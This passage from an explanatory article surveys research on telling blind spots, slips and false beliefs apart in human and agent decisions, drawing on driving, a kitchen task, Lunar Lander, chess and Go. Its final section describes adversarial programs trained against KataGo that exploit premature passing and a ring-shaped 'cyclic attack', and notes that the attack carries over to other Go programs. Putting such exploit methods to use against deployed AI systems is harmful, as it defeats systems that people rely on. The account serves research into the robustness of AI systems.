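3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability for every observation.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

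Suppose the current estimates are that 10% of observations are blind spots, and that labels are unacceptable 20% of the time for blind spots and 1% of the time for safe observations. An observation with one unacceptable label out of ten then has a 25% chance of being a blind spot. With two out of ten, the chance is 89%, but a majority vote would classify the observation as safe in either case.

For corrections, the authors set the 1% to zero, since a perfect helper never objects to a safe action. A single objection then proves a blind spot. The method depends most on trusting the human here, and a real person would not merit that trust. If someone wrongly intervenes 1% of the time, a safe observation that comes up 100 times has a 63% chance of drawing at least one false objection, which would be enough to label it a blind spot.

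The authors train a random forest on the combined labels. Blind spots are rare, so a model trained on the raw data could score well by predicting "safe" everywhere. To prevent this, they repeat the blind-spot examples until the two classes are balanced. The balanced data makes the model predict blind spots too often, so they hold back 30% of the data and choose a cutoff at which the model flags the same share of observations as Dawid-Skene estimated. When an observation scores above the cutoff, the agent asks the helper for the best action, takes it, and then returns to its own policy.

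The Dawid-Skene step can also go wrong when true cases are rare. *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (He, 2026) tested STAPLE, a similar algorithm that merges several experts' outlines of a structure in a medical image. When the structure filled 5% of the image, STAPLE scored 0.28 out of 1 for overlap with the truth, against 0.84 for a majority vote. With so few true cases, the estimates can drift from round to round until the algorithm labels everything as background, and a blind-spot detector that failed this way would never trigger a request for help.

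### Bad fruit and copper pipes

The two test games each hide one feature from the agent. In this version of Catcher, the agent learns in simulation to move under falling fruit. In the "real" game, some of the fruit on the right-hand side of the screen is bad. The agent should keep away from bad fruit and loses 100 points for being directly under it, but cannot tell it from good fruit. In a variant of Flappy Bird, the agent learns in simulation to fly high and swoop down through gaps between pipes. The real game adds copper pipes, where the agent should fly low and loses 100 points for flying high, but it cannot see what a pipe is made of.

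Ramakrishnan and colleagues scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of flagged observations that are blind spots with the share of blind spots that the model flags, and has a maximum of 1. In Catcher, with a strict helper who accepted only the best action, the scores were above 0.99 when the helper labelled randomly chosen states, but just under 0.5 with either corrections or demonstrations. With a lenient helper, who objected only to serious mistakes, the scores on states in the training data were about 0.83 for random states, 0.64 for corrections and 0.21 for demonstrations. Reviewing the demonstrations to remove false mismatches lowered the score to 0.08.

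Performance drops when games start from random states because of where the data were collected. A good player moves away from bad fruit at once, so demonstrations contain almost no states close to it, even though the agent will end up in such states. Corrections follow the agent's own path and get nearer to the bad fruit, but the helper steps in before the agent reaches the worst states, so an agent that starts a game in one of them has no data about it.

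The gameplay results were less clear-cut. In Flappy Bird with a lenient helper, an agent that never asked for help scored −316 and one that always asked scored 13. An agent trained on corrections scored −125 and asked at 14% of steps, while one trained on raw demonstrations scored −186 and asked at 23%. The agent trained on reviewed demonstrations asked at only 5% of steps and scored −373, worse than never asking. False alarms in the raw data had led the agent to ask for help more often, which kept it out of some unfamiliar states. The review correctly classified flying slightly too high early on as acceptable, so the agent continued without asking and reached states that no demonstration had covered.

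Over-flagging is easier to defend here than in the 2019 hand-off, because the helper who responds to a flag is always right, and the only harm from an extra flag is an unnecessary question.

The 2020 paper also filled some of the gaps in the data. The system used the corrections to estimate which states tend to follow which, and extended each "unacceptable" label a few steps into the future. In Catcher this worked about as well as letting the agent continue its mistakes uncorrected during data collection, which would be unsafe in the real world. Adding some corrections to a fixed set of demonstrations helped in both games.

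### Dropping the optimality assumptions

The original experiments assumed that the helper always demonstrated the best action and that the agent's policy was optimal in the simulator. The 2020 paper relaxed both assumptions in Catcher, using 50,000 labels from demonstrations. The "varied" helper picked at random among the acceptable actions, and the "undertrained" agent trained for only a limited time in the simulator.

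| Helper | Agent | Dawid-Skene accuracy | Reward | How often the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Optimal | 48% | 44.9 | 29% |
| Varied | Optimal | 93% | −9.7 | 15% |
| Optimal | Undertrained | 39% | 53.9 | 51% |
| Varied | Undertrained | 94% | 17.7 | 9% |

A less consistent helper nearly doubled the accuracy because of how Dawid-Skene groups observations. It finds two groups with different label patterns, but these need not be "safe" and "blind spot". With an optimal helper, the safe observations split in two. On the left of the screen, where the game matches the simulator, helper and agent never disagreed. On the right they sometimes did, even where the agent's action was acceptable. The algorithm separated the observations with no mismatches from all the others, and so put many safe ones in with the blind spots. The varied helper disagreed with the agent occasionally everywhere,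 but much more often in blind spots, so the algorithm found the right dividing line.

Reward still fell, because with the varied helper the algorithm underestimated how common blind spots were, so the cutoff was too high and the agent asked too rarely. When the algorithm had the true frequency, the varied data led to much more reward than the optimal data. That frequency is unknown in practice, but using a third of the labels for optimal demonstrations to estimate it, and the rest for varied ones, also did much better than varied data alone.

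The undertrained agent earned more for nearly the opposite reason. It disagreed with the optimal helper in so many safe states that the algorithm inferred that blind spots were common, and the agent asked for help half the time. Its lack of skill also helped it in Catcher, because an agent that is bad at getting under fruit is less often under bad fruit.

According to the paper's abstract, relaxing the two assumptions improved the models' performance. With both relaxed, the labels were better and the agent needed far fewer questions, but it earned less than half the original reward. The varied helper still never chose an unacceptable action, so the experiment shows that the method can cope with a human who has habits and whims. If the human had a blind spot, the method would attribute the resulting mismatches to the agent.

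### What would settle who was wrong

Suppose an agent keeps driving in 1,000 states that look alike to it, and a driver pulls over in 50 of them. If the driver is presumed right, the agent has a blind spot. Under the 2019 rules, the same 50 disagreements are human errors if no missing feature is active. The conclusion depends on who is presumed right, and either presumption can be wrong. In the earlier ambulance example, blaming the human was wrong in 66% of disagreements, and blaming the agent would have been wrong in the other 34%.

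He makes the same point about two doctors who outline a tumour differently. Without strong prior knowledge about the doctors, the outlines are equally consistent with either one being at fault. Two judges who each answer yes or no produce four patterns of answers, which give three independent counts once the total is fixed. That is too few to determine the five unknowns: how often the true answer is yes, and two error rates for each judge. With three independent judges there are seven counts and seven unknowns, as *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains for diagnostic tests.

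A third judge helps only under certain conditions, though. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of these methods, gives a typical requirement. For yes-or-no questions, it amounts to each judge's answers depending on the truth. An agent that drives on regardless of what is behind it fails this requirement, so one would need two more observers besides the driver. The judges' errors must also be independent. A second agent from the same simulator would miss the same ambulances, and the two agents would outvote the driver every time. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) addresses this problem for language models, which can share errors because they share training data. Without independence, the Dawid-Skene method cannot recover the truth, and the data yield only a range of possible answers.

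Outcomes are more direct evidence. If an ambulance overtakes within half a minute of the driver pulling over, the driver was probably right. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out when records of decisions and outcomes can reveal systematic mistakes in settings such as medical diagnosis and pretrial release, where researchers do not know what the decision maker knew or wanted. But a record usually includes the outcome of only one of the two actions. If nothing overtakes and the driver loses ten seconds, the log doesn't show what would have happened if the driver had kept going.

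The remaining option is to find the missing feature. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that looks for features its demonstrations leave unclear, names them in plain language and asks for demonstrations that address them. This should work for features the robot can already measure, but to detect a siren, it would need someone to add a microphone. If the microphone picks up a siren in 48 of the 50 disputed states and hardly ever in the other 950, the agent was at fault. If it picks up sirens about equally often in both groups, sirens don't explain why the driver pulled over, and the search has to move on to another cue or to the driver.

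## Telling a blind spot from a slip or a false belief: a kitchen task and a landing game

A cook puts sugar in the soup instead of salt. An observer who has the recipe and knows which jar is which can be sure this is an error, but not why it happened. The cook may be unable to tell the jars apart (a blind spot), may know the right jar but have grabbed the wrong one in a hurry (a slip), or may be wrong about what an action does, for example believing that sugar will thicken the soup (a false belief).

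*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for separating the first two. An observer watches an "actor", which can be a person, a robot or a program, and tries to work out which features the actor cannot see. The observer knows the true state of the world and the best policy for it, so the optimality and fidelity assumptions hold from the start.

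### The Generative Error Model

The method describes how an actor with a possible blind spot comes to choose an action, and then runs that description backwards from the actions to the blind spot. The description has five steps:

1. A hidden list of zeros and ones, the blind-spot vector b, has one entry for each feature of the state. A 1 means that the actor cannot observe that feature.
2. The actor receives the true state with those features blanked out.
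3. The actor fills in the blanks, which produces an imagined state. Someone who cannot tell red from green might take every object to be green.
4. The actor takes the best action for the imagined state with probability 1 − η, and a random action with probability η. The noise rate η stands for slips.
5. The observer checks the action against the true state and records whether it was an error.

To run this backwards, the observer scores every combination of b and η:

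P(b, η | data) ∝ P(b) · P(η) · ∏ᵢ Σₛ P(s | oᵢ) · P(aᵢ | s, η)

Here oᵢ is what the actor sees at step i, aᵢ is the action taken, and s runs over the states the actor might be imagining. The score is the prior plausibility of the combination multiplied by the probability of each recorded action.

The formula omits the error labels because the true state and the action determine them. Correct actions therefore count as evidence too. For example, a cook who always finds the flour can presumably see it. The 2019 rules labeled each disagreement separately and could not use this kind of pattern.

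In a small task, a computer can score every combination of blind-spot vector and noise rate, then rescale the scores to add up to 1. For larger tasks, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use Gibbs sampling. The program draws a blind-spot vector, favouring those that fit the data well given the current noise rate, then draws a noise rate in the same way given that vector, and repeats. The share of draws in which a combination appears approximates its probability. The program sums over the imagined states instead of drawing them, because they depend so closely on the blind-spot vector that the sampled values would otherwise rarely change.

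### A colour-blind program

The first test used a program that had to collect green objects and avoid red ones on a ten-by-ten grid. The state had three features: the horizontal distance to the object, the vertical distance and the colour. The program could not see colour, treated every object as green and acted at random 10% of the time. Given 100 recorded actions, the model assigned a probability of 70% to the correct one of eight possible answers, that colour was hidden and both distances were visible.

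It was much worse at estimating the noise. The most likely rate was 40%, which was four times the program's true rate and the highest value the researchers allowed. The estimate was this high because a high noise rate can easily explain almost any set of actions.

The model also estimates what the actor puts in place of a missing feature. Here it assigned about 80% probability to the program assuming green. The researchers point out that an actor who is 80% sure of green every time would look the same as one who assumes green eight times in ten.

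### Salt and sugar

The second test used real people in a mock kitchen. Participants studied a menu of three dishes for two minutes, then made 25 dishes from memory as orders came in, with another minute to look at the menu after every five dishes. The kitchen had 14 ingredients in 14 places, and the researchers deliberately gave participants no way to tell the salt from the sugar. Each action was either picking an ingredient or serving the dish. Adding an ingredient that did not belong or serving an incomplete dish counted as an error.

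About 24% of the 2,420 recorded actions were errors. Mistakes with salt and sugar made up 7.23% of all actions and other mistakes 16.78%, so forgetting and carelessness caused more than twice as many errors as the blind spot did.

The model analysed each participant separately and had to name exactly which places, up to three, held an ingredient the person could not identify. There were about 470 possible answers, so a random guess would be right about 0.2% of the time, while the model was right about 30% of the time. An answer that found the salt but missed the sugar counted as wrong, so the score understates how often the model was at least partly right. Still, a diagnosis that is wrong about 70% of the time is too unreliable to justify redesigning a particular cook's kitchen.

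Some of the failures may have been unavoidable, because the researchers took the correct answer from the layout of the kitchen, not from the participants. Someone who happened to guess the two jars correctly at the start and stuck to that guess would have made no salt errors, so their actions would have shown no sign of the blind spot.

### When slips look like blind spots

Ramakrishnan and colleagues also ran the model with the noise rate fixed at 1%. It did very poorly on the kitchen data, because a rate that low couldn't account for people's frequent mistakes, and the model attributed them to extra blind spots instead. With the rate fixed at 20%, close to the true average, the results were about as good as when the model estimated the rate itself.

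A small example shows how the two explanations compete. Suppose that a recipe calls for salt ten times, and the cook takes the sugar next to it on four of them. There are two candidate explanations:

- The cook cannot tell the jars apart, guesses each time and rarely slips otherwise. Any particular sequence of ten guesses has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.0010.
- The cook sees both jars perfectly well but grabs the wrong one 40% of the time. A particular sequence with four errors has a probability of 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 0.0012.

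The data hardly favour either explanation. An observer who initially thought a blind spot 50% likely would lower that to 45%, and one who started at 10% would lower it to 8%.

Other ingredients can break the tie. Suppose the recipe also calls for flour ten times, and the cook never confuses it with the rice beside it. The probability of this is 0.90 for a cook who slips 1% of the time, but 0.006 for one who slips 40% of the time. With both ingredients included, the record is about 120 times more likely under a blind spot for salt than under carelessness.

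If the cook instead takes the rice four times in ten, carelessness explains both sets of errors. A model with noise fixed at 1% does not allow for that much carelessness. Under this model, the flour errors have a probability of about one in 100 million if they are slips, and about one in a thousand if the cook cannot tell flour from rice. The model therefore infers a second blind spot, even if the cook has perfect eyesight.

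The researchers acknowledge that the problem can be "ill-posed" when the data are very noisy, and they recommend strong prior assumptions. But when the data are as evenly balanced as in the salt example, those assumptions largely determine the answer.

This method also gives wrong answers when its model omits a relevant feature. If a diner has asked for no salt and the observer has only the recipe, the model can only classify the cook's correct decision to leave out the salt as a blind spot or a slip.

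### A mistaken idea of how things move

The noise rate in the Generative Error Model covers several causes of error. Ramakrishnan and colleagues list carelessness, limited training and "an incorrect model of the world". But an incorrect model does not produce random errors. A driver who underestimates how far a car slides on ice will brake too late every time, despite seeing the ice and braking exactly as intended.

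*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) treats such mistakes as nearly optimal under the person's false beliefs about the *dynamics*, the rules for how actions change the state. Action values depend on the dynamics, so an action can have a large value gap under the real dynamics and none under the dynamics the person believes in.

The method searches for dynamics that would make the person's actions sensible. It assumes that people usually choose good actions but sometimes choose worse ones, according to

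P(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′),

where the sum covers all the available actions. Suppose that firing a spacecraft's left engine is really worth 2 and firing the right one is worth 0, but the pilot believes in dynamics that reverse these values. A pilot with correct beliefs would fire the right engine 12% of the time, and this pilot does so 88% of the time. After five right-engine choices in such states, the false belief explains the record about 22,000 times better.

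The real values and beliefs are unknown, so the program estimates both together. It adjusts the estimates to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, with a penalty when the values and the believed dynamics are inconsistent. They are consistent if each action's value equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state the believed dynamics predict. A record of what happened after each action would not reveal the belief, because it shows only the real dynamics.

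This approach requires knowing the person's goal. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains why behaviour alone cannot reveal both goals and beliefs. In a task with ten states and two actions, a complete record of how often someone chooses each action in each state provides ten independent numbers, but the rewards, beliefs and discount factor contain 211 unknowns by the survey's count. If the goal is also in doubt, a learner that assumes the person's beliefs are correct can infer the wrong goal, as *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) shows.

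Knowing the goal removes only ten of the 211 unknowns, so researchers also have to restrict the form of the beliefs. Rawat and Rust give the example of a study of professional tennis players. The researchers could safely assume that servers wanted to win the game, and with some restrictions they recovered what the servers believed about how serve direction affected their chances.

One task is not enough to identify a person's beliefs, even when their goal is known. If a pilot always heads for the same landing site, a belief that every action leads straight there would explain anything the pilot does. Reddy and colleagues therefore record several tasks with different goals and look for one set of beliefs that fits them all. In a simulated test, a user steered a moving point as if it had no inertia, and the method recovered that belief.

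### The landing game

Reddy and colleagues then studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible flag positions was a separate task. After a short practice, each participant played 45 rounds without assistance and 45 with it, in an order that varied between participants. Because the game itself was the real world here, a simulator could not have left anything out.

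Without assistance, the players often crashed. They agreed that they understood the task (an average of 6.42 on a seven-point scale) but mostly disagreed that their intended actions were carried out (2.75). The researchers varied seven parameters of the game's physics and found that speed mattered far more than the other six. The players' actions would have been closest to optimal in a slower game than the one they were playing. Forces are weaker in a slower game, which fits the researchers' impression that players underestimated gravity.

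When a player gave a command, the assistance program worked out where the spacecraft would have gone under the slower physics, then chose the action that would produce the most similar movement in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose to 5.25, even though the program was replacing some of their commands.

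This is good evidence that the inferred physics was useful, but weaker evidence that the players believed in it. Reddy and colleagues note that nobody can compare the inferred dynamics with a person's true beliefs, so they rely on the success of the assistance as indirect support. But the assistance also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which might help players whatever they believed. The study compared the assistance only with no assistance, not with another way of slowing the craft.

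Slow reactions could produce the same result. Unassisted players took only 18 actions a minute, compared with 84 with assistance. Someone who knows exactly how fast the spacecraft will fall but cannot respond in time will also play in a way that suits a slower game. That would violate the same-follow-up assumption without involving any false belief. The same physics fitted each participant's play, which suggests a cause that most people share, but slow reactions are as widespread as mistaken intuitions about gravity. Another explanation, from Reddy and colleagues, is that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to work through.

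### Choosing a remedy

Each diagnosis suggests a different kind of help.

| Diagnosis | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Blind spot | The cook cannot tell salt from sugar | Label the jars, or add a sensor or alert |
| Slip | The cook knows the right jar but takes the wrong one | Practice, reminders or help with attention |
| False belief | The pilot misjudges how the spacecraft will move | Teach the real dynamics, or translate the pilot's commands |

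Choosing the wrong remedy for an error wastes effort. In the kitchen task, labelling the salt and sugar could have prevented at most about 30% of the errors, and reminding people to concentrate would not have helped them tell one from the other.

Trying a remedy can also be a better test than collecting more of the same data. In the example with four salt errors in ten, we could not tell a blind spot from carelessness using the record alone, but we probably could by labeling each jar. If the errors stop, the cook had been unable to tell the jars apart. In the landing game, one could ask players to take their hands off the controls and predict where the spacecraft will be a second later. Players who were only slow should get this right.

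People may also correct their false beliefs with experience, whereas Reddy and colleagues assume that these beliefs stay fixed. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues tried to speed up the correction in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023). They used recordings of people learning to control a robot arm to model how each movement changes a person's idea of how the arm responds. The robot then used this model to plan movements that would teach the person.

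Ten participants used hand gestures to steer a real robot arm that drifted to one side. The teaching robot exaggerated the drift at first, and participants' commands were closer to optimal with its help than when they learned alone. The researchers could not observe participants' beliefs either, so they had to judge understanding by these commands. Unlike a system that translates commands, the teaching aims to leave people able to control the arm without help.

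### Short-sighted plans and ignored objects

Some mistakes do not fit any of the three categories. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin et al., 2021) gives the example of someone who leaves home without their keys. If the person turns back after one step, the mistake looks like a slip, but if they get as far as the bus stop, they probably failed to plan ahead.

The researchers showed people animations of an agent collecting gems in a maze of locked doors. In one, the agent used a key on the wrong door and could no longer reach the gem it was after. Viewers could still tell which gem that was. A standard model that allows only for random errors in individual actions (slips) switched its inference to a different gem, because that was the only one the agent could still reach without a key. A model that included both short-sighted planning and slips matched the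 viewers' judgements much better, with an overall correlation of 0.87. For animations that contained only slips, the simpler models did slightly better. But the study tested how people explain mistakes, and viewers can be wrong about the cause.

A person can also see an object but leave it out of their plan. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) model a driver who plans with only some of the surrounding objects. Whether the driver includes an object depends on its usefulness to the plan, the effort of tracking it, and habits such as ignoring ice. The method estimates these habits from the driver's path. When a simulated driver ignored ice, an alternative model that allowed for random errors and a hidden liking for ice could not reproduce the path.

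The method also recovered the habits of simulated drivers in ten real traffic scenes, from about 12 minutes of driving per driver. In a simpler test world, a habit of ignoring traffic cones was easier to detect than one of ignoring parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that the simulated drivers usually paid attention to parked cars despite the habit, so their driving gave little evidence of it. Banerjee and colleagues have not yet tested the method on human drivers.

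When the agent is a program, researchers can measure its internal activity as well as its actions. Okcu, Wang and colleagues did this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026) for 3,194 decisions by a language model in a grid with a key and a locked door. They used the model's internal activity to estimate which state it believed it was in, and its choices to estimate how much it valued each state. The *belief-action gap* is how much less value the chosen action has than the best action, given the estimated belief. The gap is zero when an agent is confidently wrong about its position but chooses the best action for that belief, and positive when it knows where it is and still chooses badly.

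When the model reasoned before acting, the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the researchers' estimates of its position became less accurate. The estimated values were rough and, when the model had reasoned first, predicted only 45% of its choices in new data. Okcu and colleagues caution that the gap does not show what caused an individual failure. But in three cases they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then tried to walk through it.

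## Chess and Go: human moves graded by programs

In chess and Go, the simulator is the game itself. A program that learns chess by playing against itself follows the same rules as a person at a board, so the fidelity assumption holds for the board. Game logs list every move, so the record is usually exact. Both players normally want to win, although someone who needs only a draw to win a tournament has a different goal. The main doubts concern the other two assumptions, that the program's play is optimal and that the person could follow up a move as well as the program would.

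### Positions with a known answer

Chess has no dice and no hidden cards, so every position has a definite result if both sides play perfectly, either a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. This result is called the position's *minimax value* because each player is assumed to maximise their own result while the opponent tries to minimise it.

The value of a position can be worked out backwards from the end of the game. If a player has a move to a position that is lost for the opponent, the player's position is a win. If every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, the player's position is a loss. Anything else is a draw. This calculation is far too long for a full board, but computers have finished it for positions with only a few pieces, and a *tablebase* lists the results.

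Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a tablebase to grade human chess moves in positions with up to six pieces. They call a move a *blunder* if it worsens the minimax value for the player who makes it, for example by turning a win into a draw. If a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, this is the value-gap rule with a threshold of zero. The threshold can be zero because the tablebase's values contain no error.

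The positions came from about 200 million amateur games on an internet chess server and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. Anderson and colleagues left out positions that were already lost for the player to move, because no move could make them worse. That left 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 by top players. Minimax grading is limited in lost positions because it gives a stubborn defence the same value as a move that allows immediate checkmate, although only the defence gives a fallible opponent a chance to go wrong.

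Anderson and colleagues decided against using an ordinary chess *engine*, a program that searches ahead and scores positions, as ground truth. Engines have long been stronger than the best humans, but they usually can't guarantee that their top-scoring move is best. An engine may score one move higher than another when both lead to the same result, and there is no clear rule for how large a difference in score makes the second move an error. The labels would then mix the player's mistakes with quirks of the engine. Using a tablebase avoids this but restricts the study to endgames, whereas an engine could have graded far more moves because it can handle any position.

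### Difficulty, skill and time

To measure how dangerous a position is, Anderson and colleagues divide the number of blunders by the number of legal moves. They call this ratio the *blunder potential*, β. If nine of ten legal moves are blunders, β is 0.9, and someone who moves at random will blunder 90% of the time. People do much better than that. Their blunder rate roughly follows

β / (c − (c − 1)β),

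which is the rate for a player who is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. The best fit for c was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. When β is 0.5, the formula gives blunder rates of about 6% and 1%. When β is 0.9, it gives about 38% and 8%.

The position affected the error rate more than the player's skill did. Among amateurs, a 0.2 increase in blunder potential (β) raised the error rate more than a 600-point increase in rating lowered it, even though a player with a 600-point advantage almost always wins. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often at a β of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. Time also had a modest effect. In three-minute games, the blunder rate rose sharply in the last few seconds but barely changed when players had more than about ten seconds left.

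Anderson and colleagues also tried to predict blunders, using a sample in which half the decisions were blunders. Predictions based on features of the position were right 75% of the time, compared with 55% for the players' ratings and 53% for the time remaining. Adding ratings and time to the position features didn't help. When the researchers held the exact position fixed, the player's rating alone was more informative, predicting blunders with 62% accuracy.

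An error count is a poor measure of a player's skill, even when every move counted as an error really was one. A player with many blunders may simply have faced many dangerous positions. A fair comparison requires players who faced the same decisions, or at least similarly difficult ones.

In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In the examples given, the player had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so the blunders weren't gambles for a better result. The study doesn't explain the pattern. Strong players may have learned a rule of thumb that fails in these positions, which would make their errors systematic.

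### A move that depends on the next move

A tablebase grades each move as if both sides will play perfectly afterward. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives a small example of why this can be unfair to a person even when the rules and values are exactly right.

A user first chooses left or right. Left ends the task with a reward of 0.5. Right leads to a second choice, where right gives a reward of 1 and left gives a reward of -1. The optimal policy is to go right twice, so going right first has a value of 1, and a user who goes left first has a value gap of 0.5.

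Now suppose the user finds the correct second move with probability p. Going right is then worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1,

which exceeds 0.5 only if p is above 0.75. Someone who finds the move 60% of the time would average 0.2 by going right and 0.5 by going left. For anyone below 75%, the supposedly inferior branch is the better choice, and the value-gap rule would call it an error. The mistake lies in crediting the user with a second move that only the agent can be relied on to make.

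A chess player may have to choose between a certain draw and a position that wins with one exact move and loses with every other. Judged against a tablebase, taking the draw is a blunder. But because a draw is worth half a point, it is the better choice for a player who would find the exact move less than half the time.

The opponent's reply also matters. Anderson and colleagues mention *speculative play*, in which a player choosing between two moves that both lead to a theoretical draw picks the one that gives the opponent more chances to go wrong. Both moves have the same minimax value.

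Advice based on the optimal policy can also do harm. Dieckow and Murena consider a user who goes left at the start and would guess at the second choice, and an assistant that always suggests going right. If the user accepts each suggestion with probability α, the average reward is

(1 − α)/2 + α².

When α is 0.25, the user earns about 0.44 with the advice, less than the 0.5 they earn without it, because they sometimes follow the advice into the risky branch and then ignore it at the second choice. The advice helps only when α is above 0.5, the point at which the user makes the correct second move 75% of the time.

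The remedy is to value the first move by what the person is likely to do next. Dieckow and Murena's assistant estimates the user's habits from their responses and plans around them. In simulated navigation tasks where users rarely accepted advice, it scored clearly higher than an assistant that suggested the optimal action. Its results suffered most when it greatly overestimated how often the user would accept advice. Grading carries the same risk, because a grader who overestimates how well a person will play later will mistake sensible caution for error.

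### Positions that are equal only for an engine

Evidence from chess suggests that this difference between machine values and human results is common, though usually small. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) studied 1,661 opening positions that the engine Stockfish 18 rates as almost even, within 10 *centipawns* (hundredths of a pawn) of zero. Players on the website Lichess reached these positions about 16 million times in October 2025.

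For each position, Park measured the difference between the actual results and those predicted by the players' ratings, called the position's *skew*. The skew was typically about two percentage points of score, favouring White in some positions and Black in others. To check that this was more than noise, Park split the accounts into two groups and measured every skew separately in each. Within the same opening family, a position whose skew was one point higher in the first group had, on average, a skew 0.69 points higher in the second. Measurement noise could explain why this figure is below 1. The pattern recurred in games from June 2026, including games between accounts absent from the October data.

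In 71 positions, both groups had a skew of at least five points in the same direction. Five points is about the effect of a 50-point rating advantage. Among Park's examples, the skews in sharp, tactical lines range from 8 to 18 points, and some quiet positions had skews of 8 to 11 points. The engine's small remaining preferences explain very little of this, because within the band Park studied, a difference of 10 centipawns went with only about half a percentage point of score.

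An engine may rate two moves about equally even though human results after them differ by several points. A player who chooses the slightly lower-rated move because people tend to do well with it could be making a good decision that the engine grades as a small mistake.

Park cautions that the data don't show why the skews exist. A position may be harder for one side to play, or the players who choose it may have prepared the line at home. Thinking times fit both explanations. The disfavoured side thought for longer than players in comparable neutral positions, and the favoured side moved faster, as a player would from memory. The cause matters for judging an individual because, if it is preparation, a player who copies the popular move without studying the line may get none of the benefit.

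### Blunders and the clock

The clock is the closest thing in chess to an omitted feature. A player who runs out of time normally loses, but a tablebase's grade for a position doesn't depend on how much time is left. With two seconds left, a simple draw may be a better choice than a win that requires thirty exact moves. Limited reaction time can similarly change the best choice in an emergency.

Human play gets worse as time runs out. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) reports that moves in its sample of Lichess games fell short of the engine's best by an average of 60 centipawns when players had more than half their time left, and by 136 when they had less than 5%. Players in time trouble may also face harder positions, which could explain some of the difference.

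To separate the two causes, Dziwniel and Lu trained a model to predict human moves from the board, the players' ratings and the clock, then changed only the clock input. On boards where people had been in severe time trouble, people blundered 11.6% of the time, and the model blundered 11.4% of the time when given the true clock. When the model was given a clock showing plenty of time on the same boards, its rate fell to 9.0%, so the clock accounts for about a fifth of its blunders in these positions. Dziwniel and Lu caution that this describes models fitted to the data, not human behaviour itself. The result agrees with the finding by Anderson and colleagues that the position matters more than the time available.

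The experiment also measures a weakness of behaviour cloning. A second model, which received no clock information, played worse than people who had plenty of time and better than people under time pressure. In severe time trouble, its moves were about 15 centipawns better than the human ones. A clone that lacks information about what causes people's errors can hide those errors, as the clone in the 2019 driving method could hide slips.

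Anderson and colleagues found that players blundered more often on moves they had thought about for longer, even in the same position. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* reports a similar pattern in chess after controlling for time pressure and for how hard the position is for an engine, possibly because people think longest when they find a decision difficult. Thinking time could help with the diagnosis problem from the kitchen task, because a blunder after a long think is unlikely to be a hasty slip, although the player may still have miscalculated.

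### How a weak player beats a superhuman Go program

In full-size Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory, and a connected group is captured when it has no empty points next to it. The game has about 10¹⁷² possible states, so nobody has a tablebase for it, and any grader has to be a program whose play is strong but not known to be optimal.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, is the usual choice for grading human Go moves. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search, measured in *visits*, then explores possible continuations. KataGo learned mainly by playing itself and is far stronger than any human. An idealised form of such self-play provably arrives at a strategy that no opponent can exploit, which would seem to support the optimality assumption.

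In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network to predict its replies. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

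The team patched KataGo to block this trick and trained another attacker. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the whole ring because KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time. This *cyclic attack* won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, and 72% against the unpatched version at ten million visits. At both settings, KataGo is well beyond the level of the best human players.

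The adversarial programs that beat KataGo lose to amateurs, even though no professional can match KataGo in an even game. Human experts have also learned the cyclic attack and used it to beat several top programs without computer assistance. The assumption that the program plays optimally therefore fails badly in these positions, which people handle with little trouble. If an amateur rescued a ring-shaped group in time, KataGo's values could mark the rescue as a wasted move.

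Checking a human move with a second program may not help. The cyclic attack also works on ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Golaxy and FineArt, according to the research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Programs with the same weakness would agree with each other and disagree with the human, as two driving agents from the same simulator would.

One explanation, from the online discussion *Go has been un-solved*, is that the network learns a shortcut for judging whether a group has enough empty points around it. The shortcut works more than 99.9% of the time, so training does little to push the network toward a method that also works for rings. On this account, KataGo has a blind spot because it didn't visit the relevant positions often enough in training. Unlike the driving agent with its missing ambulances, it had a complete simulator and full information about the board.

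### Attempts to repair the weakness

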